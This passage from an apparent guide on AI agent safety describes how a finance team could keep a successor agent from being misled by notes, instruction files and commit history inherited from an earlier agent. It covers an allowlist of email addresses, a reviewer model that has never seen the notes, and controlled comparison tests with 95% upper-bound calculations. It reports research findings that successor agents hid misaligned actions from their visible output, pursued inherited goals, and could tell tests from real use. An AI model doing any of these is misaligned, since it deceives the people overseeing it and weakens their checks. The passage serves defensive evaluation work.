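If an agent has to maintain the resource regularly, the new owner should replace the text the agent will read with a new project description, a new instruction file, and comments that someone on the team has written or at least checked. The owner should archive the old versions for people to consult, and consider starting a new project history, because a coding agent can read the messages attached to every past change.

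A line telling the successor to ignore its predecessor's notes is weak protection. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, none of the agent programs followed a rule marked as highest priority in its file. Xu and colleagues recommend controls that don't depend on the model detecting a problem, such as a list of addresses the agent may contact and a check on what it writes for later sessions. For the nightly report, the email service could allow messages only to the accountants and the auditor.

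Redwood Research suggests monitoring an agent with a copy of the model that has no access to the long-term memory. The finance team could do the same by having a model that has never seen the project's notes review the successor's actions each week. It might miss something that only makes sense with the background, but it can't be misled by inherited notes into treating an odd transfer as normal practice.

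Recording what the successor reads also helps. Zhang and colleagues' system stores a fixed version of each set of files that it gives an agent. If the successor later behaves strangely, the team can find the exact text it had at the time, even if somebody has edited the files since.

### Testing successors with and without the resource

An operator can measure the remaining influence by giving some successors the inherited resource and others a clean substitute, then comparing what they do. Cloos and colleagues' comparison of experienced and new agents is a good model to follow, because only the files differed. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies how a user's claims persist in an agent's files. Its later session runs in isolation and never receives the earlier conversation, so whatever it picks up must have come through a saved file.

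For the finance team, the test could run like this:

1. The team makes two isolated copies of the working environment, with invented data, new test credentials and tools that log every call but change nothing outside.
2. One copy contains the resource as the old agent left it after review. The other contains a version that a person or a different model built from the human request.
3. The team writes a set of ordinary tasks, such as adding a column or fixing a failed run, and decides in advance what counts as a bad outcome. Examples are contacting an unknown address, creating an account or extending an expiry date.
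4. Fresh agents with the same model, program and instructions carry out the tasks in each copy, and every run starts from an unchanged copy.
5. Somebody counts the bad outcomes from the logs, without relying on the agents' own reports. In Das and colleagues' runs with explicitly stated goals, the successor kept its misaligned action out of its visible output 53% of the time.

Attempts should count as well as completed actions. In the same experiments, successors tried to carry out the inherited goal in 32% of runs even when they had no opportunity to do so.

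Suppose the agents with the inherited resource produce no bad outcome in 100 runs. The true rate, p, could still be above zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which 100 clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The bound is therefore about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean runs, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

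Whether 3% is low enough depends on how often an agent will use the resource. If a successor works on it once a month, a 3% rate means about a 30% chance of at least one bad outcome in a year. If a job calls a model every night, the same rate means about 11 bad nights a year. A clean result from 100 runs is therefore reasonable support for letting an agent maintain the dashboard, but weak support for relying on the nightly report.

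Small differences between the two copies are also hard to interpret. If six of 100 runs go wrong with the inherited resource and one of 100 with the substitute, a gap at least that large would occur about 12% of the time even if the resource made no difference. The six runs are still worth reading individually.

The bound applies only to the tasks in the test. If a planted instruction takes effect in two-thirds of the sessions where its topic comes up, five such sessions have a 99.6% chance of revealing it, but a thousand sessions on other topics may not reveal it at all. The team will therefore learn more from running 50 different tasks twice each than from running one task 100 times. The tasks should include rare occasions such as the year-end close, and some runs should use a simulated later date.

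Even varied single-session tests would miss an effect that builds up as the successor writes its own notes, so some runs should span several sessions with the files carried over. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* makes the same argument for following a repaired agent over time. The team should also check that the successor's figures are correct, because a list of bad outcomes won't catch an inherited mistake that only makes a total wrong.

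The comparison can't detect a fault in the model's weights, since agents in both copies have it. The absolute number of bad outcomes might reveal it, unless the model behaves better when it suspects a test. UK AISI found that every model it examined could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked. The test also doesn't cover the accountant who pastes in old notes. The result holds only for one model in one program, so the team should repeat the test when either changes.

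If successors with the inherited resource do worse, the team can use Cloos and colleagues' method instead of deleting the resource straight away. This means removing one piece of text at a time, starting with the instruction files and comments, and rerunning the failed tasks after each removal.
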